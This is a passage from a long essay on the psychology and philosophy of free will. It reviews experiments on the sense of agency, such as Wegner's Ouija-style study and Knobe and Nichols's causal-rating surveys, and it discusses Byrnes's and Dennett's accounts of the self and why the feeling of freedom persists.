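The two models are hard to test against each other, because people usually predict that they will get what they are aiming for. Schreiner and colleagues separated goals from predictions by giving people false feedback. Sixteen people in each of two experiments moved a pen across a tablet, trying to send a cursor through a target at the edge of a screen with one quick, straight movement. The cursor was invisible, and a cloak and a wooden cover hid their arms. The target then turned green to signal a hit or red to signal a miss, but after actual hits and near misses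 the colour was false about half the time. After some of the 480 trials, people rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 ("no control") to 100 ("full control").

On the comparator model, true feedback should produce high ratings, even when it shows a miss. Someone whose movement was off target should have predicted a miss, so they should feel that they caused a red target but not a green one. On the goal model, green should always produce higher ratings than red, since everyone was trying to hit the target.

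The results strongly favoured the goal model. Estimated ratings were about 21 points higher after green than after red in the first experiment, and about 38 points higher in the second. Whether the feedback was true made little difference in the first experiment, and that small difference was in the opposite direction to the one the comparator model predicts. In every main comparison, the data were more than 10^90 times as probable under the goal model.

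The second experiment included wider misses, up to twice the target's width away, in case the comparator's predictions are too imprecise to register a near miss. Green still raised ratings about as much. Schreiner and colleagues add that if a forward model were too crude to detect such misses, people could hardly rely on it to judge what they control.

A more serious weakness is that the test assumes people's brains predicted a miss whenever they missed. People couldn't see the cursor, and they missed on 69% of trials in the first experiment and 76% in the second. Someone who misjudges how the pen moves a hidden cursor may send the wrong command and still predict a hit. In that case the comparator would also produce a strong sense of agency after a green target. The researchers checked whether people started their next movement more slowly after a miss, which would suggest they had registered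 it, and found no slowing. They suggest that misses were too common to cause any, but perhaps people hadn't detected them.

The ratings may also reflect judgements more than feelings. Green meant success, and people like to take credit for success, so a self-serving bias would produce the same pattern. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Other studies suggest that both the goal and the movement matter. In one kind of task, people steer a dot towards a target with keys, and in some conditions the computer ignores any key press that would send the dot the wrong way. People then have less control over the dot, but they do better and report more control. By contrast, *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people chased falling targets with a cursor. When the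 experimenters made the cursor drift or counted missed targets as hits, people's ratings of control depended more on how well the cursor followed the hand than on the number of hits.

Charalampaki and colleagues tried to avoid the problems with ratings. Forty people played a computer game in which they swung a ball around a pole to hit a target. They threw twice in each round, and on one throw the computer distorted either the visible movement of the arm or the path of the ball. People picked the throw they had controlled and said how confident they were. On average, their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for arm and ball. But people whose confidence was a good guide for the arm were not especially likely to be good judges for the ball. The researchers cautiously suggest that the brain uses separate processes for agency over the body and over outcomes.

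The brain plausibly combines several cues, including predictions, goals and ease of selection, and gives the most weight to those that are available and reliable. Schreiner and colleagues object that this makes the comparator model hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that the comparator had little weight in a particular experiment. The objection is fair, and defenders need to say in advance when the comparator should matter. Either way, the explanation uses only ordinary causal processes, as a deflationary account requires.

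### Inferring that a thought caused an action

Another explanation is that people experience will when they interpret their own thought as the cause of their action. The psychologists Wegner and Wheatley proposed this in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), where they ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. The branch moves, and when we look back later and think the same thing, it moves again. We would probably begin to feel that we were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think we are in the same position with our own arms and legs, in that we think of a movement, observe it, and infer that the thought produced it.

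The inference depends on three conditions:

- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the action. Someone who drives to work on a day off without thinking about it feels little will, because no thought of doing so came first.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits the action. A weight hanging from a chain tends to swing the way its holder expects, but it responds so confusingly to the hand that the holder can't match the movement to an intention. It seems to swing by itself.
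- **Exclusivity:** the action has no other apparent cause. Wegner and Fuller had students answer easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of a partner, supposedly by sensing tiny movements in the partner's fingers, which rested on theirs. The partner heard no questions and made no such movements. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, but gave the partner 37% of the credit for the answers.

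Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with an experiment inspired by the Ouija board. Each of 51 students sat opposite an assistant pretending to be another participant. The two rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the student marked on a line how much they had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

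The students also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate had secret instructions to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds before the stop, five seconds before it, or within about a second of it. When the word came just before the stop, students tended to feel that they had intended the stop, even though the confederate had forced it.

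This is good evidence that the timing of a thought affects whether people claim an action. But the setting was deliberately ambiguous, since both people had their hands on the board and the students couldn't be sure who had stopped it. Their ratings may have been judgements about an unclear joint action, so they are weak evidence that the ordinary feeling of moving your own hand depends on the same inference. The theory also seems to fit much everyday action badly. The psychologist Gerald Zuriff points out that walking to work feels intentional at every step, though people don't have a separate thought before each one.

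### What follows from the errors

Wegner and Wheatley conclude that the experience of will is not a direct perception of what causes an action. They argue that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and that the link people seem to experience between the two may or may not exist. As support, they cite Benjamin Libet's studies of finger movements. Libet found that the brain's electrical activity began to change about 550 milliseconds before the finger moved, but people's reported intention to move came 350 to 400 milliseconds after that change began.

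Libet's result doesn't show that the intention has no effect on the movement. Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins distinguish having an intention from noticing it. Libet's participants reported when they noticed their intention, which they might have formed earlier. George Ainslie suggests that the early brain activity may be the first idea of moving, before any decision to go ahead.

In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner says that experiences of will often don't match the actual causes of action, and so might not be direct perceptions of thought causing action. He went further in answering critics, arguing that if the feeling came directly from the causing, it would never be wrong. Since it is sometimes wrong, he concluded that it is never correct. He thought that a feeling that was only sometimes correct would require two systems in the mind, one for the real cases and one for the mistaken ones.

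This argument fails because the same system can produce both accurate and mistaken feelings of will, just as a smoke alarm uses the same sensor when it detects a fire and when burnt toast sets it off. In the same reply, Wegner accepts that the system that produces the feeling of will is accurate much of the time. He can claim at most that the feeling is never a direct perception of causes, but an indirect indicator can still be accurate.

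In 2004, the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle compared the sensation of willing an action to hunger. People often feel hungry when they don't need food, yet we still treat hunger as informative about the body. Similarly, the sensation of willing an action can be mistaken, even often, and still help us tell actions that come from our own psychological states from those that don't.

Hardcastle admits that the comparison with hunger is limited, because scientists know much more about how hunger relates to hormones in the blood than about what the sensation of will tracks. The psychologist Gene Heyman suggests that it tracks how far behaviour responds to its consequences. Reward or disapproval can change whether you wink at a friend, but has little effect on whether you blink at a puff of air. If Heyman is right, the sense of agency roughly tracks something close to the responsiveness to reasons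 that Fischer and Ravizza think freedom requires. The fit is imperfect, because the students in Wegner and Fuller's experiment gave well-chosen answers but took only part of the credit for them.

We also can't tell from these experiments how often the sense of agency misleads people in ordinary life. The researchers set out to cause errors, using hidden arrows, false feedback and a confederate with secret instructions. This is a good way to find out which cues people use, but it doesn't tell us much about how reliable those cues normally are.

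### Which illusions the evidence supports

The word "illusion" clearly fits some cases. The students who felt they had intended the confederate's stops were mistaken, and so were the people who felt extra control over colours that followed a matching arrow.

People may also have the impression that they directly observe their thoughts causing their actions. The evidence suggests that they don't, since researchers can change the experience by changing cues unrelated to the real cause. Jack and Robbins accept this but would call the impression a mistaken theory rather than an illusion. They note that an illusion persists after you learn the truth, as when two lines of equal length still look unequal after you measure them. Nothing in the experience of lifting a cup forces you to believe that you are directly observing what causes the movement. This seems right, so people could give up the theory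 without losing the sense of agency.

The evidence doesn't support the much stronger claim that conscious intentions never cause actions. Wegner denied making that claim, and said that thought very probably does cause action. Frith rejects the idea that the experience of agency is a mere side effect, because people who feel responsible for their choices can anticipate regret and may choose differently as a result.

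These experiments test whether people are right about having caused an event, not whether the choice behind it was determined or whether the chooser could have done otherwise, so they don't show that free will is an illusion. Wegner's theory might still threaten free will if it implied that conscious deliberation has no effect on what people do. Nahmias (2002) reads it that way, and argues that such a theory is inconsistent with the important role Wegner gives the experience of will in our moral lives. In reply to his critics, Wegner defended a weaker theory, on which deliberation can still affect what people do. A compatibilist can accept that people are sometimes wrong about which actions are theirs.

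## The self that seems to do the choosing

Suppose you snap at a friend because you are tired. You might say that you did it, or that it was just the tiredness. People usually accept that a free decision can have causes, as when someone chooses tea because they like it. A cause seems to threaten freedom when it appears to act on the chooser from outside. So whether a caused decision seems free depends partly on what people count as part of themselves.

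### Three conceptions of the self

The philosophers Knobe and Nichols, in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, distinguish three ways of drawing the boundary.

On the bodily conception, a person is the skin and everything inside it. If a falling tree breaks John's leg, it has hit John. No discovery about John's brain could show that something else controls his actions, because his brain is part of him.

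On the psychological conception, a person consists of memories, convictions, desires and other mental states. John's broken leg is then a problem he faces, like bad weather. He would lack control if his mental states made no difference to his behaviour, but not if his beliefs and desires fully explained it.

On the executive conception, the self is something beyond its mental states that considers them and then decides. Suppose John longs to be a famous guitarist but suffers from terrible stage fright. On this view, the longing and the fright are parts of his situation, and John himself is whoever weighs them up. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid wrote, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling". Knobe and Nichols compare this self to a president who listens to advisers but can go against them. If beliefs and desires fully explain John's behaviour, this self has no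 further part in producing it.

Yudkowsky's advice to see "me" as part of physics reassures people who think of the self as a body or a mind. But people who picture the self as an executive will reply that physical causes only advise it.

### Where people draw the boundary

Knobe and Nichols suspect that people use all three conceptions and switch between them without noticing. They compare this with how people think about companies. Looking out over a city, you might point to some buildings and say they are part of Microsoft. But if you look closely at the bricks and mortar of one building, it can seem odd that a physical object could be part of a corporation. Similarly, when people look at John from a distance, everything in him counts as part of John. When they look closely at one of his decisions, his fears start to seem like something he has to deal with, and he seems to be only an executive.

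To test this, Knobe and Nichols described small events to groups of 30 to 41 people, either students or visitors to a New York park. People rated statements about the cause from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree").

| Event | Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| John blinks to signal to a friend | John caused his eye to blink | 5.5 |
| John blinks because he is startled and upset | John caused his eye to blink | 2.6 |
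| John's hand trembles because he thought about asking for a promotion | John caused his hand to tremble | 3.8 |
| The same | John's thoughts caused his hand to tremble | 5.8 |
| A nerve disease makes John's arm twitch and knock a glass to the floor | John caused his arm to twitch | 2.0 |
| The same | John caused the loud noise | 4.8 |
| John, afraid of bees, pulls his hand away from one | John caused his hand to move | 6.1 |
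| John's hand trembles instead | John caused his hand to move | 4.0 |
| John pulls his hand away and knocks over some milk | John caused the milk to spill | 5.0 |
| John's hand trembles and knocks over some milk | John caused the milk to spill | 5.5 |

The promotion story is hard to reconcile with the psychological conception, since people were much readier to blame John's thoughts than John himself. More strangely, people were inclined to say that John caused the noise but not the twitch, even though his arm made the noise only by twitching. Knobe and Nichols's explanation is that the noise makes people think about the wider scene, in which they count John's nerves as part of him.

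They could not find another explanation that fits all of these results, but the wording may explain them. "John caused his arm to twitch" suggests that he did something to his arm, while "John caused the loud noise" is a normal way to describe an accident. The bee stories fit this reading. Some of the ratings are close to 4, the midpoint, so they show a divided group more than one that saw John's feelings as separate from John.

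Another experiment tested more directly whether people believe in an executive self. In its scenario, John can stop a rat's electric shocks by moving his hand, but all his desires, urges and thoughts, conscious and unconscious, are against moving it. People leaned towards agreeing that he might still move it (4.85). They mostly rejected the same claim about a computer programmed entirely not to move its robotic hand (2.48). Perhaps they imagined that John has a self that can overrule every mental state. But they may also have found it hard to believe that he would feel no pity at all for the rat, and pity would be a mental state in favour of moving his hand.

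None of these studies measured whether people felt that their freedom was under threat. Knobe and Nichols infer that they did. They assume that people hold John responsible only for what John caused, so if a detailed explanation of a decision makes his mental states seem external to him, he no longer seems responsible for it. This would explain one of their earlier results. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including decisions. Only 14% of one group said that a person there could be fully morally responsible, but 72% of another group held a man there fully responsible for burning down his house to kill his family.

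In a follow-up, *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*, Knobe uses the executive to explain the "bypassing" that Nahmias described. If you hear that a house burned down, and then that an event three days ago completely caused its destruction, you assume that the event was the fire. But when people hear that earlier events completely cause what someone does, they tend to conclude that the person's wants make no difference. Nahmias calls this a mistake. Knobe thinks it follows from how people understand acting for a reason. They think a self considers its reasons and then chooses, without the reasons causing the choice.

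Nahmias and Thompson reply in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that most people have no such theory. They told students about Jill, who wears a cap that lets neuroscientists read all her brain activity. The scientists predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it, even when she changes her mind at the last second to trick them. Of the 122 students whose answers they analysed, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed. In a separate sample of 330 Americans, 82% agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30% agreed that people without souls would lack free will.

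These results count against the claim that people firmly believe in an executive. They are easier to reconcile with the idea that people think in terms of one when an explanation seems to leave out their thinking. Jill's story mentions that she is considering how to vote, so readers can take the brain activity to be her deliberation. A description of a universe in which the distant past causes everything gives them no similar sign that people's deliberation is included.

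### Learning to see a chooser

In a series of essays from 2024, which he later revised, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain algorithms behind human motivation, proposed an explanation for why people picture an executive at all. He calls the apparent source of our deliberate actions the "Active Self". He thinks the brain learns this concept as it learns most others, by trying to predict what will happen next.

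A rock in your hand soon stops surprising you. The specks in television static stay unpredictable, but nothing depends on them, so you stop paying attention. A live mouse holds your attention and keeps surprising you however long you watch it. The best your brain can do is learn roughly how mice behave and expect more surprises.

Byrnes argues that the brain then represents the surprise as a property of the mouse. People treat many reactions this way, as when they call a film scary or a joke funny. So the mouse seems to have a spontaneity of its own, which Byrnes calls "vitalistic force". A complicated clockwork machine may be just as hard to predict, but it doesn't seem spontaneous, because people attribute their surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together.

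If you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict the exact path of their hand, but you know that the coffee will reach their mouth. Animals and people both show this combination of surprising movements and a predictable result, and Byrnes thinks that the brain represents it as wanting.

The same combination turns up in your own mind. If the idea of going to the beach appeals to you, you can predict that you will think of a plan for getting there, but not which plan. So the brain applies the model it already has, and represents something in your head that wants to go to the beach and comes up with the plans. Byrnes thinks children probably learn the model from other people and animals before they apply it to themselves, though he says the reverse order is also plausible. The biologist Eckart Voland makes a similar claim about others coming first.

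Byrnes's account would explain why determinism seems to rule out a chooser. On this account, people model the chooser as inherently spontaneous, so an underlying mechanism would contradict the model, whereas on Deery's account people's model of a choice merely leaves out its causes. Byrnes's account could also explain why people don't think headaches are undetermined, since headaches can be surprising but don't seem to pursue goals.

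Byrnes concludes that nothing real corresponds to the Active Self. The spontaneity people perceive doesn't track any feature of the world. The clicks of a Geiger counter seem lifeless, though they may be unpredictable even in principle, while a cartoon character seems alive even in a repeat, when every frame is already fixed. If spontaneity is only a projection of our surprise, there's no reason to believe in a self that has it and starts our decisions without being caused to. The decisions, plans and efforts that people explain by the Active Self are real, but Byrnes thinks they need a different explanation. He compares the mistake to the ancient Greeks attributing lightning to Zeus.

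The account is speculative. Byrnes supports it with everyday examples and general ideas about how the brain learns, and he admits that his knowledge of research on child development is limited. Some readers of the original essays replied that they found nothing like this chooser in themselves. Byrnes doesn't claim that everyone has this concept. He thinks that people with dissociative identity disorder have more than one, and that some experienced meditators lose it.

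Whether the chooser exists also depends on how wrong a concept can be and still refer to something. Nahmias and Thompson point out that people who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space decide that solid things are not quite what they thought, rather than that solidity is an illusion. The chooser is more like solidity if it is just whatever in a person wants things and makes plans, but if spontaneity is essential to it, it doesn't exist, just as Zeus doesn't.

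### Dennett's centre of gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Daniel Dennett (1992) compares the self to an object's centre of gravity. A lamp's low centre of gravity is a good explanation of why it doesn't tip over, but a centre of gravity has no mass or colour and isn't made of anything. Even if it always coincided with a particular iron atom, it would be a mistake to say that the centre of gravity is that atom. It's an abstraction that people use to predict what objects will do.

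Dennett thinks a self is a more complicated abstraction of this kind. People make sense of themselves and each other by telling stories about what someone believes, wants and has done. The self is the character at the centre of the story, and looking for it in the brain would be like looking for the lamp's centre of gravity with a microscope.

Dennett argues that a story about a self can exist without a real self to write it, even though Ishmael's story needed Melville. He imagines a robot that understands nothing, yet prints out an autobiography beginning "Call me Gilbert". When someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes being hit with a bat. When the robot gets stuck in a closet, it prints a request for help. It would be natural to start treating Gilbert as the one who needs help, although no self wrote the story.

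Dennett describes many partly independent processes that cooperate well enough to look like a single commander. The evidence comes from patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient feels a pencil in a bag with the left hand, the information goes to the right half, but the left half usually controls speech. Sometimes the left hand presses the point hard into the palm. Pain signals reach both halves, so the patient starts guessing sharp objects aloud, and smiles produced by the right half show when a guess is close. The patient then names the pencil, apparently as anyone else would.

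This shows that behaviour can look unified without a single place where all the information comes together. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people, whose brain halves are in constant contact. Dennett agrees with the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga that the surgery reveals a talent everyone has, but the patients might instead have developed it after the operation.

Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, says that the self is "not an illusion, but rather an abstraction", like the Equator. A sailor who expects to see a line on the water is mistaken about the Equator, but the Equator is still useful for navigation. Dennett and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because Dennett also denies that anyone is in command and thinks people overestimate how unified they are. But he would call this mistake a false belief about the self, while Byrnes makes it part of the concept of the Active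 Self.

### The hidden cigarette

Byrnes gives an example that challenges both views. Someone who is trying to quit smoking remembers that there's a cigarette at the bottom of their father's bag. They empty the bag, take the cigarette and put everything else back. Afterwards they say that they did it "without thinking".

That can't be literally true, because the plan had several steps and relied on knowledge of the bag and its owner. But it doesn't seem right to say they did it deliberately either. Byrnes explains that the idea of smoking appealed to them, and that the idea of themselves smoking would have put them off but never came to mind. Longer planning usually involves thinking about yourself, which would have brought up the unwelcome self-image and stopped them, but this plan was quick enough to finish first. People feel that the Active Self is behind a plan when the plan still appeals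 to them once they notice themselves making it.

If Byrnes is right, wanting, planning and skilful movement can all happen without any apparent chooser, so the chooser can't be what produces them. This is good evidence against an executive. But the smoker's case also suggests that the feeling of being the chooser tracks whether the person's thoughts about themselves were involved, which is a real difference between the smoker and someone who decides to have a cigarette.

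On Dennett's view, the smoker has an autobiography whose main character is giving up cigarettes. An episode in which that character carefully unpacks a bag to get one doesn't fit, so it becomes something that happened "without thinking". Dennett expects this because he thinks people retell their lives "with scant attention to the question of truth". But if the self were simply the main character of the smoker's own version, a flattering edit could change who took the cigarette, which the father would not accept.

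Dennett can answer that the self belongs to the best interpretation of everything a person does, and that other people are interpreters too. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, argues that Dennett realised only part of the analogy's potential, and puts the self at the centre of a person's psychology instead of their narrative. The craving and the plan would then presumably count towards the smoker's self even if the smoker never mentioned them.

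### What a deflationary account gives up and keeps

A deflationary account has to give up the uncaused chooser, but this may be less of a loss than it seems. In the story about the rat, an executive could move John's hand only by going against everything he thought and wanted. It would have to act for no reason that John had, and it's hard to see why that would make the movement more his own.

The account can still include a person with memories, values and plans. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) describes how such a person could deliberate without "an agent within the agent". The brain maintains goals, searches memory for ways to reach them and imagines how each would turn out. Conscious effort guides the search, and the results affect where the effort goes next. Hills points out that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, have difficulty imagining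 the future and report a weaker sense of self. We would expect this if a self depends on memories and imagined futures.

The account still has to distinguish the smoker's wish to quit from the craving, and it can't do so by attributing only the wish to the executive. Hills separates the "I" that coordinates action from the "me" that people are aware of when they reflect, including their memories and ideas about the future. People regard an action as their own free choice when the "I" does what the "me" wants, and the smoker's "I" did not. But the smoker would probably have left the bag alone if their father had walked in. The process that produced the action therefore responded to reasons to some degree, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory "I wasn't myself" may not be much of an excuse.

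Including people's values in the self answers the worry that their decisions bypass them, but not the Consequence Argument, since people's values also have causes that go back to before they were born. An executive seems to escape that argument because nothing in the past made it choose as it did, but it did not choose what it is like, so Galen Strawson's regress applies to it too.

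## Why the feeling persists when people accept a deflationary account

Someone can agree that there is no uncaused chooser and, ten minutes later, feel exactly like one while deciding whether to have another biscuit. The psychologist John Bargh and his former student Brian Earp, in *The will is caused, not free*, think this is normal. They write that people who reject free will intellectually "still feel it in their personal lives as much as everyone else". They give no data, but if they are right, their claim suggests an objection to deflationary accounts, which we can call the resistance argument:

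1. The sense of being a free self is part of human nature.
2. Accepting an argument against it doesn't remove it.
3. So nobody can live by a deflationary account.
4. An account that nobody can live by leaves something out.
5. So deflationary accounts leave something out.

The first two claims are psychological, and there is some evidence about both. The third doesn't follow from them as it stands, because people can live by a theory that conflicts with how things seem. Bargh and Earp give the example of the sunrise. We still see the sun come up although we know the earth is turning, and astronomers see this too but have no trouble planning their observations.

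### Illusions that survive knowledge

Optical illusions show how a feeling can persist after you learn it is wrong. Two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outward and the other with arrowheads pointing inward, still look unequal after you measure them. The brain estimates length from cues in the picture, not from what you learned by measuring.

Choosing may work in a similar way. Yudkowsky's planning program had to list the bus and the bicycle as options before it could compare them. If we added "your output is already determined" to its data, it would still have to list both, because that fact doesn't specify which one it will output. If the feeling of freedom is what such a list is like from the inside, people who accept determinism should keep having it for as long as they make choices. So this deflationary account predicts the second premise. Libertarians also expect the feeling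 to persist, since they think it is accurate, so its persistence doesn't favour either side.

The comparison with the lines explains how the feeling of freedom could persist even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the feeling is false. We know the lines are equal because we can measure them, but nobody can measure whether a choice was open.

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) claims that selves do not exist and that the brain instead builds a model of the whole organism, including its body, emotions and thinking. In ordinary waking life, the organism can't recognise this as a model because introspection doesn't reach the processes that produce it, much as you don't notice the glass in a very clean window. On this theory, people who become convinced that there are no selves will still feel that they are someone who has been convinced.

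Metzinger suspects that determinism is just as hard to absorb. In *The Forbidden Fruit Intuition*, Metzinger (2006) asks readers who already accept determinism and a compatibilist view of freedom to try to feel that they could never have acted otherwise. He thinks that much of the anger in public debates about free will comes from an intuition that people cannot integrate this into their conscious experience of themselves.

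This is an invitation to introspect, not an experiment, and many readers may fail. But a compatibilist may not need to succeed. Yudkowsky thinks people could, in a true sense, have acted otherwise, so someone who accepts his account has no reason to try to get rid of every feeling that they could have done so.

Byrnes instead explains the feeling's persistence by learning. On his account, described in the previous section, people's brains learn to represent a spontaneous chooser, the Active Self. By adulthood this model has made hundreds of millions of correct predictions, so the brain gives it high credence. Byrnes says that trying to imagine this uncaused chooser with a mechanism underneath is like trying to imagine a square circle, so people tend to reject the mechanism.

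He also compares the chooser to a well-known silhouette of a spinning dancer, who can seem to turn in either direction. If you had seen her turn clockwise thousands of times a day for months, you would find it very hard to see her turn the other way.

If this is right, the model's success is weak evidence for an uncaused chooser. The model predicts, for example, that if you want to go to the beach, you will think of a way to get there. That prediction comes true whether or not a mechanism produces the plan. Its successes are good reason to think of yourself as someone who wants things and makes plans, but they are not a test of the further idea that nothing causes your wants.

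Byrnes's account also casts doubt on the first premise, because it treats the chooser as a concept that people learn, partly from their culture. He notes that the Roman poet Lucretius located the mind in the chest, whereas most of Byrnes's readers would feel that their decisions happen in their heads. This isn't strong evidence about what Romans felt, since Lucretius was stating a theory. Still, if the chooser is a learned concept, it might not be part of human nature, even if it is very hard to shake off.

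### What people read into stories about prediction

In Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter's study of Jill and her brain-reading cap, students overwhelmingly agreed that she voted of her own free will. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people who give this answer haven't fully accepted the story. They thought readers assume free choices are undetermined and bring that assumption to the story.

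They tested this by giving some people the story about Jill and others a version in which the neuroscientists manipulate her into voting for a different candidate. The text stayed on the screen while people answered questions. Among the 102 people whose answers they analysed, 94% of those who read the prediction story said that Jill chose freely, and everyone who read the manipulation story said that she didn't. The researchers then compared these two groups on whether Jill could have done something else:

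| Question | Prediction, "free" | Manipulation, "not free" |
|---|---|---|
| Could Jill have voted for someone else after the pattern of brain activity occurred? | 69% yes | 12% yes |
| Could she have voted for someone else once she was aware of how she was going to vote? | 81% yes | 26% yes |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% yes | 21% yes |

Rose and colleagues call this effect "intrusion". They argue that if a prediction is perfectly accurate, Jill cannot do anything else, so people who said she could had misread the story.

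But some of these people may have read it correctly. Jill sometimes changes her mind at the last second to trick the scientists, and they predict that too. Someone could reasonably think that she might have changed her mind about the vote, and that her brain activity would then have been different. Accurate prediction also doesn't obviously remove the ability to choose otherwise, since you can still order the steak even if your partner always knows that you will order the fish.

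Another of their experiments addresses the first of these worries. In a simpler story, scientists predict from Jill's brain activity that she will press a button with her left hand. Readers rated from 1 to 7 whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. The average was 5.23 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.12 when they manipulated it. This is better evidence of intrusion, though the story mentioned only activity in the motor cortex, so some readers may have imagined that the rest of the brain could differ. The effect also varied between questions. In an earlier experiment with the button story, only 24% of those who called Jill's choice free said that she could have used her right hand after the brain activity occurred, and the figure was about the same for the manipulation story.

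None of these stories said outright that everything is determined. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, used stories that come much closer to saying so, and analysed answers from 1,296 people. In one, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. In another, the universe repeatedly restarts from the same conditions, and everything must happen the same way each time. Other versions replaced Jeremy with a robot or mentioned no particular action.

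The researchers asked people to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely the person or robot was to do something different. The stories imply that the answer is 0, but half of those who read about a particular action gave a higher number, as did 64% of those who read a general version. These people also attributed more free will than those who answered 0, and the difference was larger for humans than for robots. Any number above 0 counted as a mistake, so some of these people may have been hedging. But hedging doesn't explain why they attributed more free will, particularly to humans.

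These studies suggest that many people find it hard to keep determinism in mind when thinking about a human choice. They don't show that the feeling of freedom persists after people accept determinism, because participants were only asked to imagine that it was true, and two-thirds of those in the larger study thought the scenarios were impossible. A direct test would measure the feeling in the same people before and after they came to accept determinism.

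Rose and colleagues instead rely on an analogy with a study by Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, in which professional scientists judged statements under time pressure. The scientists tended to accept some that they presumably knew to be wrong, such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. Rose and colleagues expect that people who accept perfect neuroscientific prediction would similarly keep the idea of undetermined choice. Kelemen's result makes this plausible, but nobody in her study was making a choice about their own life.

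### Resentment and the moment of choice

Accepting determinism also seems to have little effect on how people react to one another. P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, points out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help you or hurt you, but you will resent it much more if they wanted to hurt you. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to other people's goodwill or ill will "reactive attitudes".

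Learning that someone was pushed, or didn't realise we were there, removes our resentment without changing how we see them. If the person is, say, a small child, we instead take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, thinking about how to manage, treat or train them and not about what they owe us. We can also take this attitude to ordinary adults, perhaps to get some relief from a difficult relationship, but Strawson thinks people can't normally keep it up for long or in every case.

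Strawson makes two replies to the worry that, if determinism were true, we should take the objective attitude to everyone. First, determinism doesn't imply that everyone is like a small child, or that nobody ever means any harm, so it doesn't give us the kind of reason that normally makes resentment inappropriate. Second, we couldn't give up the reactive attitudes wholesale even if we had a theoretical reason to. According to The Open University, he calls this "practically inconceivable". In a later book, which McKenna and Russell quote in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson’s “Freedom and Resentment”*, Strawson says that our nature secures these attitudes against arguments that they are unjustified.

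The resistance argument needs the second reply, the weaker of the two. A jealous person may be unable to stop being jealous, but that doesn't make the jealousy reasonable. Interpreters disagree about how much Strawson relied on this reply. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) notes that readers often take the essay's central argument to be about what people are psychologically capable of, but that it can be read differently. De Mesel reports in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that Strawson later gave up one of the essay's arguments that determinism is irrelevant to responsibility, and accepted that responsible people must have been able to do otherwise.

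Resentment is different from the feeling of freedom. A very forgiving person could stop resenting people altogether and still feel that the choice between tea and coffee was up to them.

Galen Strawson thinks his regress argument shows that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. But suppose you accept the argument and then find a wallet full of cash in an empty street. You still have to decide whether to hand it in, and the argument doesn't settle that choice. The website Sloww quotes Strawson as saying that even someone who believes the argument can't help "living that moment as a moment of radical freedom".

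It does seem impossible to avoid deciding. You can't wait to see what you will do with the wallet, because waiting is itself something you could decide to do. But being unable to avoid a decision is different from experiencing it as radically free. In the 2004 survey by Nahmias and colleagues, most students said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different. These students couldn't avoid choosing either, but if they described their experience correctly, they experienced a more modest freedom, which a deflationary account can accept.

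### Reports that the doer disappears

Some long-term meditators say that the sense of being a doer does go away. They describe walking, talking and working much as before, but without the impression that someone inside is doing it. Byrnes takes such reports seriously, and his theory can explain them. If planning and movement don't depend on the Active Self, the brain could stop using the concept without becoming less competent. The smoker who unpacked their father's bag "without thinking" may have stopped using the concept for a minute or so.

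If the reports are accurate, the felt self is not always permanent. At most, argument alone doesn't remove it, and long training sometimes does. But there are good reasons to be cautious about the reports. Other people can check that a meditator still cooks and drives competently, but only the meditator can report that the feeling of being a doer has gone. Many meditators also learn from their tradition that there is no self, so they know what they are supposed to find. In *Splendor and misery of self-models*, an interview with Limanowski and Millière, Metzinger (2018) similarly argues that all reports about the innermost core of the self are dubious because people's theories inevitably influence them. He also warns that an experience can feel like an insight without being one.

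Metzinger raises a further difficulty by comparing introspection to checking whether the light in a refrigerator goes out when the door is closed. The light is on every time you open the door to look. Similarly, when you look inward to find out what your most basic sense of self is like, the effort of directing your attention makes you feel like someone who is directing it. So you probably can't confirm that this feeling is absent by checking at the time, and have to rely on memory.

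This difficulty should lead people to find a doer too often, so it doesn't explain away the meditators' reports. It casts more doubt on people who always find a chooser when they look inward and conclude that one is always there.

The evidence casts doubt on the claim that nobody can lose the felt self, since a single reliable case would refute it. We can't tell from it how often people lose the felt self, how completely they lose it, or whether they also lose the feeling of freedom. A meditator with no sense of a doer still has to choose from a menu, and may still experience several dishes as available.

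### Deliberating while believing in determinism

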